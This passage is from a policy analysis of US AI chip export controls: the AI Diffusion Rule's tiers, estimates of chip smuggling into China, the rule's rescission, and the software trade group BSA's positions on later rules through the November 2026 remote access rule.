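The Gulf states offer the closest thing to a test, because AI chip exports there have required American licences since 2023. By July 2025 the Commerce Department had not approved chips for billions of dollars of planned projects, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Even so, Huawei found little interest in the United Arab Emirates. This supports the rule's defenders only modestly, because Gulf buyers could still hope for American approval and would have had less hope under a full cap. Some American officials wanted faster approvals before Huawei could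 lock in customers, while others saw Nvidia's dominance as a reason to demand stricter security.

A better test would need a country that faced a firm American limit for several years while Huawei had chips to export. Signed contracts and deliveries there would show whether buyers switched to Huawei.

Chinese AI models can spread without Chinese chips, because anyone can download a model with published weights and run it on Nvidia hardware. In *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, the AI company Hugging Face reports that use of downloadable models that need less computing power is growing, and that Chinese chips have begun to run some popular models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in a comment on the rule that American success depends on the worldwide spread of models, because developers learn from global use. The rule's caps could have affected that spread by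 making computing power scarcer, but the popularity of a Chinese model is not evidence that its users lacked American chips.

### Did the tiers damage relations with allies?

BIS expected the tiers to encourage cooperation, because a government that gave security assurances could double its country's cap. Critics, including the trade groups, expected the tiers to cause resentment. The seven Republican senators called Israel's place in the middle tier inexplicable.

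The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule, which put only ten of the European Union's 27 members in the top tier. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said in a joint statement that they were concerned about the restrictions on the other 17. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and said they looked forward to discussing the matter with the incoming administration. The split was awkward for a single market because a Polish company could not have used the top-tier exception even for a data centre in Germany.

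Malaysia, also in the middle tier, was cooperating with Washington on chip shipments before the compliance date. In March 2025 its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the United States had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules, as Fortune (2025) reported. This suggests that middle-tier status did not stop a government from helping with enforcement. But Malaysia was responding to direct pressure over smuggling, so its cooperation is weak evidence about whether the caps themselves would have worked as an incentive.

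The Commission's statement shows that the tiers caused a diplomatic dispute, but four months was too short to show lasting harm. The most useful evidence would be records of what middle-tier governments offered, or refused to offer, in return for higher caps. Anthropic's proposal to let countries change tiers suggests that even a strong supporter thought the original groups too rigid.

### Can controls on named users stop smuggling?

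In 2023, BSA argued for naming dangerous customers instead of restricting whole countries. Defenders of the rule replied that smugglers can set up new companies faster than BIS can list them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, but a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, contradicted him, Quartz reported.

The evidence is now strongly against Huang. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, published a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. Its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

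Epoch reached its figure in two ways, by adding up alleged diversions and by estimating sales on China's grey market. The alleged diversions alone total nearly 300,000 H100s, though most of the allegations are unproven in court. Epoch then had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected, and it assumed detection rates from 10 to 80 per cent. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to another Epoch analysis.

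Two large cases account for most of the alleged total. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on towards China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million in total through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

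The rule would have treated these cases very differently:

| Case | How the rule might have applied (inference) |
|---|---|
| Supermicro's alleged customer | If it was in the middle tier, a buyer of this size would have needed licences or validated end user status |
| Megaspeed | The missing processors alone equal about 111,000 H100s, more than twice a country's basic cap |
| The shipments C4ADS traced | At an average of about $270,000, purchases of this size could have used the small-order exception |

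The caps and the validated end user programme would have been most useful against very large buyers. They could still have failed if a buyer lied in its application, but BIS would have had twice-yearly reports to check. Small purchases would have escaped review, which is why Anthropic wanted a lower limit on them.

Targeted action can also work. BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the suspected customer without needing a country cap. However, BIS can only stop a named buyer after noticing it. Other options fall between a list of names and a worldwide cap. Jenner & Block suggested controls on smuggling hotspots such as Southeast Asia, and C4ADS called for real checks on users after a sale.

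These smuggling estimates exclude chips outside China that Chinese customers rent over the internet, a legal practice that BIS began to restrict in November 2026. The country caps would not have directly addressed these rentals.

Regular checks on where exported chips are would do the most to settle the dispute. If most missing chips had been sold to a few large buyers, BIS could inspect those companies by name and might not need country caps. If they had been sold to hundreds of small buyers, inspecting named companies would miss many of them, and so would caps that exempted small orders.

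## The rescission and BSA's positions since May 2025

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as quoted by Jenner & Block, called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to "stymie American innovation". The administration also said the rule would have damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). Trade groups and the European Commission had made similar complaints. BSA is not known to have commented on the rescission, then or later.

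### Dropping the rule without repealing it

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, told the bureau not to enforce the rule while it prepared a formal notice (Reed Smith, *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). BIS promised a replacement but gave no date or details (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, 2025). The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force.

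On the same day, BIS issued three guidance documents. They were not regulations, but WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) explains that exporters had to take them seriously because some licence requirements apply only if a company knows that its goods will go to a forbidden use. A company that has ignored a published warning will struggle to claim it did not know.

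The first document dealt with training AI models for companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. An exporter that knew the resulting model would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction might need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider. The same applied to Americans who supported such training, for instance under a service contract.

In the second document, BIS listed signs that a buyer might be diverting chips, including a customer that had bought no advanced chips before 2022, a large order sent to a home address, and a cloud company that could not confirm that its own customers were based outside China. The third document concerned Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS said that making them had breached American export law, so anyone who bought or used one anywhere in the world risked criminal penalties. It made an exception for people who took a chip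 apart to study it.

The formal notice took another 18 months, and the delay caused trouble. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for companies headquartered in China to a different section of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, companies could wonder whether it had stopped enforcing that requirement too. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, described concern that Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences.

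BIS responded on 31 May 2026 with guidance that the requirement had applied all along. It did not order data centres to switch off chips they had received without a licence, as the law firm Hogan Lovells noted in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). BSA had blamed legal uncertainty on the steady addition of new controls, but BIS created this uncertainty by announcing the end of a control without removing its text.

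BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same regulation that restricted remote access to AI chips. The regulation removed the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept both the exception for chips moving through the manufacturing supply chain and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips.

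### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote the export of American AI in complete packages. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* (2025) describes these "full-stack" packages as combining chips and servers with AI models, security software, data systems and cloud services. Groups of companies propose packages to the department, which consults the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the White House science office. Chosen packages get help from the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, an interagency body that supports American companies abroad, according to Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*.

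The programme reversed the emphasis of the AI Diffusion Rule and its country caps, but it did not replace the rule, since companies in the programme must still comply with export controls.

On 13 October 2025, a week before the programme's launch, BSA (2025) told the government that the programme would bring strategic benefits to the United States and its allies, particularly if it led to "greater legal and security integration" among them. This resembled BSA's April proposal for digital agreements with Japan and the United Kingdom. In both cases, BSA wanted allied governments to align their rules so that American companies could sell more easily in their markets.

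Later that month, the International Trade Administration (2025), the Commerce agency that runs the programme, asked for public comments. Aaron Cooper, BSA's senior vice president for global policy, responded by praising the White House for consulting industry, and favoured a flexible, modular design (Kelley, 2025). BSA's members had a commercial reason to want such a design, since a company that sells accounting software cannot supply a full stack by itself and would gain most from a programme that let it contribute one part.

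BSA submitted its formal comments on 11 December. On 1 April 2026, after the department's first call for proposals, BSA (2026) published a statement by Craig Albright, who leads its relations with the US government. Albright welcomed the programme and said American leadership depended on deploying full-stack systems "with partners and allies around the world". He asked for broad participation by technology companies and for policies that encourage AI use.

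Albright did not mention export licences or limits on the number of chips a country could buy. He described the American technology as "trusted and secure" but proposed no security conditions for the data centres that would house it. BSA's support for the programme is therefore weak evidence of its view of the AI Diffusion Rule. BSA could have welcomed government help with sales and still accepted some limits on them.

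### The affiliates rule

A dispute over a different export control gives better evidence of whether BSA opposes export controls in general. In September 2025 BIS issued the "affiliates rule", which automatically extended the restrictions on companies it lists by name to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more of them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Commerce Expands EAR End User Controls with New 50 Percent Rule* (2025). For example, the rule would cover a foreign company if two listed companies each owned 25 per cent of it.

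When BSA asked in 2023 for a list of named customers, it did not say how BIS should treat their subsidiaries. The affiliates rule settled that question and made lists of names much less useful, because an exporter could no longer clear a customer just by searching for it on the list. The exporter also had to find out who owned the customer, and to apply for a licence if it could not resolve its doubts, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025).

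BSA filed comments on 28 October 2025, the day before the deadline. It later said it had used them to describe the rule's practical effects and to recommend clearer guidance, compliance tools and safe harbours, which protect a company from penalties if it follows set steps.

BIS suspended the rule for a year that November as part of a trade deal. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) reports that China suspended new export controls on rare earths in exchange. A year later BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. In *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), it acknowledged that it had not considered the public comments in making that decision and said it would do so in later rulemaking. There is no sign that BSA's arguments won its members this delay.

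In August 2026, with the suspension due to end in three months, BSA's Joseph Whitlock wrote to Kessler asking for a meeting. In *Request for Meeting Regarding the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026), he called BSA's members "strong supporters of BIS and its national security mission." He wanted to know whether the rule would take effect on schedule and how BIS planned to enforce it, but he did not ask the bureau to withdraw it.

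Most of the letter explains why companies need time. BIS must publish detailed guidance before firms that sell ownership data can identify the affiliates. The makers of screening software then have to add those affiliates to their products. Exporters can install the new data, test it and correct false matches only after that. Companies also need to review existing customers and suppliers, and may have to end some of those relationships.

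Whitlock made one request that would narrow the rule itself, an exception or a delay for subsidiaries registered in "A" Group countries, most of which are US partners in international export control arrangements. BSA was thus willing to sort countries into groups when this lightened the burden on business. The "A" Group is much wider than the AI Diffusion Rule's list of 18 allies, which left out Poland, Switzerland and India.

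With the exception, a listed Chinese company could keep buying through a subsidiary in a friendly country. Smugglers have used such countries before, as with the 53,000 chips that reached China through a South Korean company. Whitlock did not discuss this risk. A delay would carry the same risk, but only while it lasted.

The letter suggests that BSA objects more to unclear terms, short deadlines and excessive breadth than to export controls in general. The polite opening is weak evidence of this, because a lobbyist asking a regulator for a meeting has every reason to praise the regulator's mission. The requests are better evidence, since BSA would be unlikely to spend effort on software testing schedules if it expected to block the rule. Endorsing a particular chip control that would cost its members a lot of business would be much stronger evidence, but BSA has not done so.

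### The remote access rule of November 2026

In November 2026 BIS restricted remote access to AI chips, which BSA had defended three years earlier. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from getting around the controls on physical shipments by renting chips in other countries. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.)

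Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies from China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in China, so the rule covers a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary but not an American company's Shanghai office. BIS will decide applications case by case.

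"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. That is less than half of what a single buyer could have received each year under the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exception. BIS adds together data centres that share workloads, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

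The rule is narrower than the ban on remote access for whole countries that BSA warned against in 2023. It exempts small users, lets larger ones apply for a licence, and allows foreign multinationals to keep serving their staff in China. It also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because BIS regulates chips sent abroad.

It is still much broader than the controls BSA was willing to consider, which would have applied to military users that BIS had named. A Chinese carmaker that trains driving software on 1,000 rented H100s has no military purpose, but its provider would need a licence. BSA's prediction that restrictions would push customers towards Chinese cloud companies is therefore relevant again, though it is too early to test.

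The advisory opinions that BSA cited in 2023, in which BIS did not treat remote use as an export, have also lost much of their force. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the new rule "materially narrows" this position without entirely overturning it. For new shipments, BIS attached a condition to the export of the chips, as it had in the AI Diffusion Rule. But it went further with chips already abroad. A data centre in Malaysia that starts renting a large number of them to a Chinese company needs a licence for the change of use, even though the chips have not moved.

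Some of BSA's older practical objections would apply as well. To use the exception for recommender systems, a provider would have to know what its customer is running, and BSA said in 2024 that providers often do not know this. Providers must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and Whitlock warned in the letter on the affiliates rule that reliable ownership information is not always available immediately.

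The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. All five were in the AI Diffusion Rule's middle tier. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, so Microsoft and Oracle can build in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor cannot. The changes BIS lists in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) include no country caps and no requirement that companies keep a share of their chips in the United States. Senators Warren and Rounds had wanted to preserve the incentive behind that requirement.

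The remote access rule, like the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect before the public could comment, although BSA had asked for early consultation. BIS's press release credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, so BIS was not its main author.

As far as is known, BSA had not publicly reacted to the rule by early December 2026. It has until 19 January 2027 to submit comments. Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February to get a licence, and BIS has threatened future export restrictions on those that continue without one.
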